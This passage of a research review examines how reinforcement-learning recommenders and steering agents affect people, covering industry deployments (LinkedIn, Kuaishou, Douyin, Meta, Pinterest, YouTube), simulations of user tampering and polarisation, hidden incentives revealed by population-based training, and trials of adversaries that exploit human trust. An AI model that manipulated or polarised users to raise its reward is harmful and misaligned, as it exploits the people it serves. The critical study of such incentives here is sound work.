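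In a one-week test at LinkedIn, the RL policy raised sessions by 0.30 per cent while sending 3.49 per cent fewer notifications. The click rate rose by 4.53 per cent, and people unfollowed notifications 4.37 per cent less often. Yuan and colleagues attribute the last two changes mainly to the lower volume. Unfollows per notification fell by only about 1 per cent, so users seem to have benefited mostly from receiving fewer messages. LinkedIn deployed the policy fully, though the team noted that a week was too short to show longer-term effects on engagement.

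LinkedIn's engineers have since tried a model that takes a target for future reward as an input, so they can adjust how strongly the policy pursues reward without changing the method. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) reports that this model produced 0.72 per cent more sessions than an earlier RL system.

### Gifts from viewers to streamers

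*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes RLIV-UA, a system that Kuaishou ran on its Kwai app to raise revenue from the virtual gifts that viewers send to live streamers. Most RL recommenders track one user from request to request, whereas RLIV-UA tracks one viewer and one streamer from each interaction to the next, however long the gap. Its state includes the pair's history, such as total watch time and the number of gifts so far.

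The system estimates the long-run number of clicks, substantial views, follows and gifts that each pair of viewer and streamer will produce. On Kwai, the estimates for follows and gifts set a multiplier on the streamer's ranking score. Gifts occur in only about 0.01 per cent of the training examples, so the model learns partly from clicks and views, which are much more common. Kuaishou's logs could store only part of each pair's history, and the team could match consecutive interactions in only 47 per cent of cases. The team therefore trained a second model to predict the missing next state. In Li and colleagues' examples, the estimated lifetime revenue from a pair rises as the viewer moves from clicking to watching to sending gifts.

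The live test ran from July to October 2024 on 20 per cent of Kwai's users, more than 20 million people. Total revenue rose by 38.64 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 60 per cent. The number of people sending gifts each week rose by 5.37 per cent, and streamers gained 8.28 per cent more new followers. If the revenue came mainly from gifts, the average giver would have spent about 32 per cent more, which would account for most of the increase.

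The system may have introduced people to streamers they were glad to support, or it may have found the viewers most prone to overspending and kept showing them the same streamers. Revenue, gifts and follows would rise either way, so the published totals can't be used to determine which happened.

The retention figure for RLIV-UA comes from a separate test on Kuaishou's short-video feed in November and December 2024. The version tested there optimised the long-run watch time of each pair instead of gifts. It raised watch time by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent, but the test did not show whether the gift version kept viewers on Kwai. In the team's simulator, built from Kuaishou data, watch time per session was more than six times as high with RLIV-UA as with an ordinary ranking model.

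### Adverts

Some apps pay people to watch adverts. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does this on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and uses RL to set the bonus for each offer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a one-step prediction falls short. A generous bonus now may raise what the user expects next time, and willingness to watch first rises and then wears off over a run of offers. A run usually has at most 6 to 20 offers and lasts about an hour. The reward for each offer is

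what the advertiser pays − λ × the bonus, if the user finishes the advert

where λ sets how much the company cares about cost. Say λ is 1, the bonus is 5 cents and the advertiser pays 8. The reward is 3 if Ruth watches to the end and 0 if she declines. If she starts the advert and gives up, it is 8, because the advertiser pays once the advert appears and Ruth earns the bonus only by finishing. The reward is therefore highest when the user gets nothing. Zhao and colleagues do not report that the policy learned to exploit this, but the list of measures in their live tests leaves out the share of users who finish.

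The first RL policy raised net profit per user by 7.7 per cent over a model that looked only one step ahead. A second version, which also trained on simulated responses, added a further 8.0 per cent. Bonus costs per user did not change significantly in either test, so the company earned more by giving the bonuses to different people. When the team switched some users back to a simpler RL method, those users saw 23.68 per cent more adverts, but profit fell by 6.6 per cent. Zhao and colleagues think the simpler method spread the bonuses over many people whom advertisers pay little to reach. If so, the more profitable policy favours users whom advertisers pay more to reach. Measures of how long users stay active over 7 and 30 days did not change significantly.

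Meta uses RL to decide how many adverts to put in each session. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that after a session with many adverts, people read fewer ordinary posts and took longer to come back (*Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*). The system's reward adds advertising revenue to a weighted measure of engagement, with a discount factor of 0.8 per session. A simpler model trained to imitate the RL system's estimates makes the live decisions, because it runs faster and is easier to interpret.

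Meta can use the estimates to add adverts to the sessions where they bring in the most money for the least lost engagement, or to remove them from the sessions where they earn the least. In a live test of removal, Meta showed about 0.5 per cent fewer adverts and time spent rose by 0.1 per cent. Meta's combined score for the financial value and quality of the adverts barely changed. Removing a similar number of adverts from random sessions raised time spent by 0.08 per cent but cut the score by 0.25 per cent. Users did about equally well under both methods, and nearly all the benefit of choosing the sessions went to Meta and its advertisers.

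Liu and colleagues give no comparable live figures for adding adverts, the use that could do more harm. Some people who keep scrolling through extra adverts may not mind them, while others may find it hard to stop. The model would send more adverts to both groups.

Pinterest uses RL to tune how it ranks adverts, with a reward that adds estimated revenue to estimated value for the user. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025), a version that counted only revenue earned more, generally at the expense of engagement, while another version of the reward led to more clicks and less revenue. The company therefore sets the balance between revenue and engagement when it writes the reward. "User value" is the company's own estimate, and the tests check it against clicks and time spent after clicking.

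Another Pinterest system is meant to benefit advertisers by adjusting their bids in advertising auctions. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) reports a seven-day test in which the cost of a click fell by 0.25 per cent while Pinterest's revenue stayed about the same. RL can also train models that write adverts. *Interactor* (2026) describes one that writes descriptions for search adverts. It raised advertising revenue by 0.74 per cent and has served the search system's main traffic since late May 2026. People also graded the descriptions, and the share with the top grade rose by 7 percentage points. Human grading can catch misleading adverts that get plenty of clicks, which a reward based on clicks alone would encourage.

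### Discounts and the customer's memory

Retailers have personalised discounts without RL. *DISCO* (Zhang, Howson and colleagues, 2024) describes how ASOS, an online fashion shop, chooses discount codes with a bandit method. In *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025), Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov worked with a large American home-decor retailer that emails each customer a daily coupon for 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20 per cent off. Their system predicts how likely each person is to buy at each discount, then chooses discounts to maximise the next day's revenue within a budget.

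In a test on more than 20 million customers in May and June 2024, a reinforcement learning system that set discounts raised revenue per customer by 4.5 per cent. It gave large discounts to people who needed persuading and small ones to people who were going to buy anyway. Presumably, some customers got a bargain they wanted while loyal ones paid more than they would have under the old system. The revenue figure combines both effects.

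Baek and colleagues then worked out mathematically what a system should do if it looked further ahead. They assumed that a customer remembers the best offer of the past few days and is less likely to buy when that offer was good. Data from customers who had received random discounts supported this. Under that assumption, the best long-run policy repeats poor offers until the customer has forgotten the last good one, then makes a good offer once. With a three-day memory, one cycle is 15 per cent off for three days, 12 per cent for three days and 20 per cent for one day. In this model, a system that looks further ahead therefore uses poor offers to lower the customer's expectations, even though this loses sales on the days between good offers.

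The retailer has not used this policy, and the model leaves out customers who notice the pattern and wait for the good day. Baek and colleagues note that Alibaba has deployed deep RL for long-term promotions in its livestream shopping service, where the system learns its own pattern from data. They chose a simpler method for their retailer partly so that managers could see why a customer got a better coupon. *Next Best Action* (2026) uses past data to estimate how a transport company could use RL with coupons to raise each rider's lifetime value. This reward, the rider's worth to the company, would rise whether coupons made travel cheaper for people who needed it or led them to pay for trips they would not otherwise have taken.

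## Why might a system that maximises long-run engagement change its users?

Imagine that a video app can show Ruth one of two items. Item A earns 1.0 units of engagement and leaves her as she is, so the app can expect 1.0 from each later item too. Item B earns only 0.8, but it moves her to a state in which every later item earns 1.3. With a discount factor γ, the two plans are worth

A every time: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

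B first: 0.8 + 1.3γ + 1.3γ² + … = 0.8 + 1.3γ/(1 − γ)

Compared with A, B gives 0.2 less reward on the first item and 0.3 more on every later one. A system that maximises only immediate reward therefore picks A, while one that maximises long-run reward picks B if its discount factor γ is above 0.4. When γ is 0.9, B's total discounted reward is 12.5 and A's is 10.

The totals are the same whatever happened to Ruth. B might be a concert film that gives her a love of jazz, or the first in a series of clips she comes to watch compulsively. She might also have loved jazz all along, in which case B changed only the app's information about her.

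The example assumes that B always works. If it works only some of the time, the app has to keep showing B, losing 0.2 each time, until Ruth changes. When γ is 0.9, this is worthwhile only if each showing has more than about a 7 per cent chance of changing her permanently. The threshold rises to 22 per cent at 0.75, the discount factor in Pinterest's RecoMind, and falls to 0.7 per cent at 0.99. A system that looks further ahead can therefore gain from changing people who are much harder to change.

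In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simplified world, every optimal policy changes a person's preferences if the changed person yields a higher average reward per step and the system plans far enough ahead. This holds however low the reward for the step that makes the change. In that world, a person has two possible sets of preferences, every action has a predictable effect, and one action switches the person permanently from the first set to the second. The system scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, as an RL recommender does when it counts clicks. In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy videos, so the first one scores −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. A system that plans for three or more videos will show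 them. The paper also notes that the same numbers can describe a case in which the influence looks desirable.

Short horizons also carry risks. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who clicks on clickbait at first and then loses trust in the recommendations. A system with a horizon of one step always chooses clickbait, while a longer horizon removes the incentive because the loss of trust lowers later rewards. Twitter's notification policy applied the same principle by holding back messages that people would probably ignore. A longer horizon lets a system benefit from influencing users slowly, but it also penalises influence that reduces engagement later.

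### How an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive

Training methods usually assume that a model's output has no effect on the data it later receives. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied cases where a system's own behaviour changes its incoming data, which they call *auto-induced distributional shift*. A news recommender can cause this by changing who uses the service, for instance when inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. It can also change what a given reader wants to click on. The effect may be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions.

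The recommender's score measured how accurately it predicted clicks, so predictable users raise the score even if they click no more than others. Companies judge their feeds mainly by engagement, so the result supports Russell's argument only where predictable users also engage more.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, hidden, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* when some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *hidden* when the training method would not lead the system to that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training, and *revealed* when it would. A system *pursues* the incentive when it behaves that way. For example, a recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict, so the incentive to do so is present. If training responds only to the score on the current article,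 nothing connects a recommendation with the later make-up of the audience, and the incentive stays hidden.

To find out which training methods keep such incentives hidden, they built two simple environments, which they call unit tests. In one, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its penalty is the square of its error. The best guess for both in the current round is zero. But whenever the guess for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number stops varying in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now but removes the penalty for the other number's variation in the next round.

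The other environment is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an RL program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next. Constant cooperation therefore yields 0 a round, and constant defection yields −0.5. Cooperating, like choosing item B, is a small sacrifice followed by a larger gain. The program's discount factor is 0, so it should ignore the later gain and defect. Defecting passes the test, which checks whether a system meant to be myopic really is.

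Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The team then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as learning speed. With large populations, the learners often failed, although each one still trained only on its immediate reward. A learner that happens to cooperate soon benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it scores well when the outer loop compares results, and the outer loop copies it. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made failure more common.

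Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 settled on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs. A learner that usually repeats its last move cooperates mostly in rounds that follow cooperation, when rewards are higher, and it attributes the higher rewards to its current move. Cooperation emerged only when the researchers chose starting conditions that favoured it, and from an ordinary start Q-learning always defected.

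Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that sacrifices reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so the outer loop does not favour it. Context swapping brought the results of both unit tests back close to those without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 learners compared after every step, in which learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

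It failed in a more realistic environment, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the program picks a user, more often from a loyal type, and a small neural network chooses the article for the top position. The user clicks on an article, and the network learns to predict which one. Showing an article always increases that user type's interest in its topic, and loyalty grows in proportion to interest in what the user saw. Population-based training, with 20 recommenders and a comparison every ten steps, made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also made interests shift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user.

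The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, the outer loop caused less shift than ordinary training did. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners could exploit the revealed incentive. Adding context swapping to the outer loop did not noticeably change the speed or extent of the shift. They point out that the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another.

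Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, re-ran the news environment 100 times and found that context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end. Constant moves between copies made the recommenders learn more slowly but more accurately in the long run. An accurate recommender shows people topics they already like, and in this environment each showing strengthens that interest.

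Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring the recommenders as if users' interests had stayed as they were at the start, or had changed only as they would under random recommendations. A recommender scored this way gains nothing by changing users' interests. Interests drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. They conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if people are *stable*, meaning that a system that is not trying to change them is unlikely to change them harmfully. They hypothesise that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hear arguments from many sides.

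### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Krueger's experiments used supervised learning and very simple RL. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) extends the argument to full RL and to political opinions. It starts from the fact that a recommender's record of a person is incomplete. Suppose two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because the subject interests her and the other because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Her interest is a hidden variable that affects what she clicks on next.

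Kasirzadeh and Evans draw this as a causal diagram with two chains. In the first, a recommendation affects the person's next response and then the reward, as designers intend. In the second, the recommendation changes the person's hidden opinions, which affect later responses and then later rewards. *User tampering* is a recommender's use of this second chain. It is *learnable* if the system can change opinions and doing so would raise its expected reward. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its policy makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect opinions. The second definition is exact, but researchers can apply it only in a simulation, where they can switch off the effect on opinions and train the system again.

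Their simulated service makes 30 recommendations per session, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for every click. It trains on five users. The "strong left" user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. The "moderate left" user clicks on 30 per cent of left-wing, 25 per cent of centrist and 10 per cent of right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist clicks on 40 per cent of centrist articles and 20 per cent of the rest. Each time the system shows a partisan user an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies that user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. That chance cannot exceed 75 per cent.

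The researchers trained a policy by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, which barely shrinks rewards over 30 steps. The policy's only inputs were the number of articles it had shown from each source and the number the user had clicked on. After training, they ran 10,000 sessions with each user.

With left-wing users, the policy showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the session, which helped to identify the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, and the users, now more polarised, clicked on them more often than they would have at the start. The policy did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom the polarisation rule did not affect, mostly received articles that suited their existing tastes. The same pattern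 appeared with users the policy had not been trained on, including one who began by clicking on 50 per cent of left-wing articles and 5 per cent of the others.

Simple arithmetic shows why this increases total clicks. Suppose that seven right-wing articles raise the strong left user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40 per cent to the 75 per cent ceiling, which takes a rise of about 9 per cent per article. Showing those seven articles loses about 2.1 clicks, because the user's click rate on right-wing articles is 30 percentage points below the initial 40 per cent. Each later left-wing article then brings 0.35 more clicks on average, so six of them make up the loss. The remaining 15 or so recommendations can add more than twice as many clicks as were lost.

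Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this policy with a crude rule that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to whichever source has earned the most clicks. The rule earned a similar total reward. They see this as a further reason for worry, because repeated training still led to tampering even though a policy that did not set out to polarise would have done about as well. The result also suggests that deliberate polarisation gained little, even in an environment that made it possible. The comparison doesn't give an exact measure of the gain, because about a third of the crude rule's first ten articles come from the opposing side and polarise the user too.

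Researchers had already proposed ways to stop RL systems from altering their own reward functions, and Kasirzadeh and Evans considered whether these would help. Most would not, because the reward function stays the same, with a click always worth 1, while the user changes. Rewarding the system for the engagement predicted by a fixed model of the user's original tastes could work in principle. But if the user later became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommendations, the system would keep recommending as though nothing had changed.

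### Do real people change like the simulated ones?

In both simulations, recommendations change users because the rules of the simulation say how they do. Krueger and colleagues stress that shift is built into their news environment, and that their finding concerns how an outer loop adds to it. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on research showing that posts from the opposing side can increase political polarisation, and also assumed that a more polarised person clicks more often on their own side's articles. They describe their environment as highly abstracted and say that it does little to help us understand how tampering would appear in practice. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) is a thesis that gave simulated RL agents rewards designed to encourage manipulation. It likewise does not claim that such manipulation is happening now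 or that current systems are capable of it.

People may also resist being changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from changing much, whereas earlier models assumed that people absorb everything they are shown. If users behaved like this, item B would be less likely to work, and a system would need a longer horizon to gain from trying it.

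Better evidence supports the weaker premise that what a recommender shows someone today affects what they choose later. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a field experiment in which recommendations increased consumption by more than exposure alone would explain. This may be because people learn about things they did not know they would like, without any change in their tastes.

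A campaign meant to make people use an app less increased their use. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a randomised experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform boosted clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each person once a clip had appeared in their feed. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5 per cent of the treatment group received a clip, against 2.3 per cent of the control group. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Use remained higher for weeks after the boost ended.

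Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had shown some people so few celebrity videos that it had little evidence they liked them. Their reactions to the clips supplied that evidence, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content. If this is right, it matches the case in which Ruth had loved jazz all along. Because the platform assigned users at random, the experiment is good evidence that the boost caused the rise in use, but it is weaker evidence about the reason, since a viewing log looks much the same whether a clip uncovers a taste or starts one. The effect is surprisingly large for a single boosted clip.

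The experiment supports an assumption of the simulations, that one early item can raise a real person's engagement for weeks. An RL system with a long horizon could be rewarded for finding such items. The experiment did not involve a system that planned ahead, however. The platform ranked videos by a weighted sum of predicted responses, and the campaign's public purpose was to reduce late-night use.

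Pinterest now deliberately rewards something similar. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards based on what users do after a recommendation, including whether they start using the service for things outside their established interests. For example, someone who came for recipes might start saving furniture ideas. In live tests these rewards improved measures of engagement and retention, and Pinterest has introduced them in several parts of its service. Many people would be glad to find a new use for a service they already like. Pinterest also takes patterns of negative engagement into account, a safeguard that the worked example lacks.

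None of this shows that an RL system has changed what people want to earn more from them. Myopic systems may also change tastes. In simulations reported in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a myopic recommender pushed users' preferences towards the same point as an RL recommender did, though less strongly. A change in taste among the users of an RL feed would therefore be weak evidence against RL, unless it was larger or more harmful than the change under a myopic feed. According to the paper, as of 2022 nobody had measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

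### Could live testing supply the long horizon?

Most deployed feeds whose designs are public look ahead a few hours at most, too short a time to benefit from a slow change in taste, though Kuaishou's RLUR gives weight to visits several days away. Even a system with a long horizon may never act on an incentive to change its users if it has too little data, training or capacity, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, Q-learning had to learn about only three sources and five kinds of user. A real feed has millions of videos, and a person's opinions change for many reasons unrelated to the app.

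The outer loop may reward longer-term effects than the model's own training does, because live tests often last for weeks and each person usually stays with one version throughout. If something a version shows people in the first week makes them use the app more in the third, the test counts that in the version's favour, even if its own training counted only the next click. Preventing this with context swapping would require the company to reshuffle users among the versions every day, which would also make it impossible to attribute the long-run effects that companies care about.

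YouTube has built a clear example of a short inner loop inside a longer outer one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe an RL model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. The model learns from a reward based on behaviour within a session. The company's real targets are what the team calls "north star" metrics of long-term user satisfaction, which take days or weeks to measure. The team writes the problem as two nested optimisations:

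θ*(Φ) = the model weights that training produces under configuration Φ

Φ* = the configuration whose trained model scores best on the north star metrics, within limits such as training cost

The configuration includes the definition of the reward, so the outer loop can change what the model is trained to increase.

Engineers used to search for good configurations by hand. Wang and colleagues automated much of this work with two agents built on Google's Gemini language models. One agent proposes changes, writes the code and checks the results on logged data. The other selects which changes to test on live users and records how they performed, and both agents use that record in later rounds. People supply the initial research idea and review the final results. The system runs roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for engineers working by hand, and the language models cost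 about $20,000 over six months.

In one case, the agents adjusted four settings of the reward using only live results. In two weeks they found a combination that raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 per cent and a watch-page metric by 0.21 per cent. Engineers had tried for several months without finding settings that improved both. The agents also wrote a new reward that accounts for whether a user is actively engaging with content on the site, which raised the two metrics by 0.05 and 0.17 per cent.

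This confirms that a company can and does select rewards by their delayed effects on people, but not that the selected versions work by changing people. The gains could all come from better matching of videos to existing tastes, and the paper does not try to distinguish the two explanations. The candidate signals for the reward include survey responses as well as watch time and retention, so the process has some information about what users think of their experience.

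The comparison with Krueger's experiments also has limits. Population-based training copied whole networks every few steps, so it could favour a particular set of weights that happened to shift users. YouTube's agents select configurations and then train a model under each one, so they have less direct control over what the model does. Their live tests are also noisier than a simulation and allow far fewer rounds of selection. But each test involves real people, whose possible responses are much more varied than simulated ones. If some reward definitions tend to produce models that build habits, repeated live testing could favour those definitions without anyone intending it.

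Other companies are automating parts of the same process. *MLE Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents improved another company's search ranking and raised search volume by 0.23 per cent, while people kept control of the objectives and the live experiments. *CORAL* (2026) goes further by placing a language model in a continuous loop with a live recommender. The model changes how the recommender divides its resources among its components, then takes the measured effect into account in the next round. People still supervise the model, but the paper describes stronger automatic guardrails, which would allow less supervision, as a natural next step.

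## How strongly can a learning system steer people when steering is its goal?

A feed's algorithm is rewarded for engagement, so any change in users' tastes is a by-product. Some researchers have built systems whose goal is to change what people do or think, such as getting them to pick one of two squares on a screen, take their medication, walk further or agree with a policy. These experiments involve real people, unlike the simulations of user tampering. Several also compare tailored with untailored influence, which live tests of feeds seldom do.

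### Laboratory games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained RL agents to steer people in three simple games. Such agents need far more practice than volunteers can provide, so the team recorded people playing each game in the ordinary way and trained a neural network to predict a player's next move from the earlier ones. The RL agent, which they call the *adversary*, practised on this simulated player. The team then tested it on new people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

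In the first game, people chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, whenever their choice paid off. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people favour one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each. It could still create a bias because people collected a reward only if they chose the square that held it. The adversary tended to put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

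The simulated player was built from the choices of 484 people. When the adversary was tested on 157 new people, they chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from two equally rewarding squares. The simulated player had chosen it 76.4 per cent of the time, so the simulation somewhat overstated the effect. The adversary also depended on a good model of its opponent. An adversary trained against a standard Q-learning program steered that program to the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but steered the simulated human there only 58.1 per cent of the time.

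The second game tested attention. People saw 350 shapes in a row and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90 per cent, and not press it for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about how a particular player was doing. The simulated player was built from the data of 770 people. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes on them. Among 139 people, the average number of errors was 11.7, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

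The third game involved trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. One version of the adversary, rewarded for its own earnings, played 209 people. It repaid a lot at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and paid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Like item B in Ruth's video app, the high early repayments were a small loss that led to a larger gain later, but in this game the people who changed their behaviour were real.

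A second version was rewarded for splitting the total earnings equally. When it played 155 people, the gap between the two sides' earnings was smaller than with random repayment. The method can be used for different goals, depending on the reward its designers choose.

A hand-written rule achieved an effect of this size without RL. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their entry in an international contest to bias people's choices in the same kind of game, with 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side. The contest tested all its entries on 3,521 people. Their rule was based on the idea that people like regular patterns, and players under it chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. Those who split their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected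 24.6, so following the bias seems to have cost about three cents.

The contest's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, read the results differently. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), they concluded that reward schedules based on mathematical models of choice worked best, ahead of those based on psychological rules of thumb. On either account, the hand-written rule did as well as Dezfouli's adversary, though the two experiments used different groups of people.

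People also differ in how easily such systems steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted small, interpretable networks to players' behaviour in a two-choice game and an attention game, and classed 36 per cent of the players as resistant. A player's pattern of choices before the steering began predicted how well the steering would work, with an absolute correlation of 0.60. A company with records of ordinary behaviour could therefore, in principle, pick out the easier targets in advance. George and colleagues propose that auditors use the same technique to look for signs of steering in activity logs.

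These games differ from a feed in important ways. Nobody starts the game with a lasting preference for the left-hand square, only a few cents depend on the choice, and the adversary controls every reward. Ruth brings years of established tastes to her video app, she can close it whenever she likes, and much of what shapes her opinions happens elsewhere. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis of *nudges*, small changes in how a choice is presented, such as making organ donation the default. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. The effect of their own rule in the game was 1.16. But platforms have millions of users and years of records to learn from, while Dezfouli and colleagues had a few hundred strangers for one session each. The games are good evidence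 that an RL agent can learn to steer people from records of their ordinary behaviour, but poor evidence of how far a feed could move them.

### Health messages

Trials of health messages follow people for months in their daily lives. Participants have agreed to receive the messages and usually share the system's goal, so these trials test how strongly a system can influence people who offer little resistance.

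One such trial is called REINFORCE, but it is unrelated to the training algorithm of the same name that YouTube used. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (2024), Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people with type 2 diabetes to receive daily text messages or none for six months. Electronic caps on the pill bottles recorded when patients took their medicine, and the RL system learned from those records which messages to send. It could vary, for instance, whether a message mentioned loved ones or told patients how many days they had taken their tablets in the past week.

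Patients who got the messages took their medicine as prescribed 74.3 per cent of the time, against 67.7 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1), so the true effect could be very small or very large. Ordinary reminders are known to help people take their medicine, and no group received untailored messages, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from tailoring. In an exploratory analysis by Lauffenburger and colleagues, 16 of the 29 patients in the message group responded about equally to every type of message. Tailoring could do little for those patients, though the sample was small.

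In the DIAMANTE trial, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*) sent messages encouraging walking to people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. One group received daily messages chosen by a bandit to try to raise the next day's step count. Another received random messages from the same collection, and a third received only a weekly question about their mood. Over 24 weeks, daily steps rose by 19 per cent in the bandit group, 1.6 per cent in the random group and 3.9 per cent in the mood-question group.

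These percentages probably overstate the effect of tailoring. By the trial's estimates, the bandit group went from 3,197 steps a day to about 3,800, while the random group went from 3,698 to about 3,760. The groups ended up almost level, and much of the difference in growth reflects the bandit group's lower start. The bandit group also got more messages. "No message" was one of the options, and it came up for 24.3 per cent of the motivational messages in the random group, against 9.3 per cent in the bandit group. Recruitment suffered during the pandemic, and the team analysed 168 people instead of the planned 276. The bandit's advantage was significant among patients recruited in clinics but not among the 105 people recruited online.

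In November 2026, Lee, Hegde and colleagues reported a far larger trial, PEARL, in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*. They assigned 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States who walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day to four groups. The first got a daily message that a bandit chose from six themes and two times of day. The bandit's reward was the person's step count over the next 24 hours compared with their usual count. The second group got messages on a theme based on the obstacles to exercise they had reported in a survey. The third got random messages, and the fourth got none.

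In the first month, the bandit group gained 296 more steps a day than the group without messages, 218 more than the group sent random messages and 238 more than the group sent survey-based messages. In the second month, which the team had chosen in advance as the main test, its lead over the group without messages was 210 steps a day, or about 4 per cent of what people walked before the trial. Its leads over the random and survey groups shrank to 147 and 135 steps and were no longer statistically significant. Random and survey-based messages did no better than sending no messages in either month.

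PEARL is therefore the best evidence so far that RL can have an effect when ordinary messages have none, and that this effect is small and may fade. The bandit sent some messages at random to keep learning, so a fully tailored version might do slightly better. The analysis covered only the 7,711 people who met the entry criteria and wore their devices often enough, a little over half of those who enrolled. In the exit survey, 37 per cent of the bandit group rated the tailoring of their messages favourably, against 27 per cent of the random group. In the group that received no messages, 11 per cent also rated the tailoring favourably, which suggests that these ratings are only a rough measure of tailoring.

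The bandit's choices depended most on fixed information: how much people had walked before the trial, their weight and their age. It may have beaten the survey in the first month by learning from thousands of people's reactions which messages suit which kind of person, more than by following changes in each person's circumstances.

The bandits in DIAMANTE and PEARL looked only a day ahead, so neither trial tested whether planning further ahead changes habits more. A trial now in preparation might do so. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes its RL system, which is meant to keep people active over the long term. The researchers are using data from an earlier trial, in which heart patients received activity suggestions at random for about three months, to simulate patients for testing the system and to set its initial assumptions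 about each real patient.

### Political persuasion, with and without personal data

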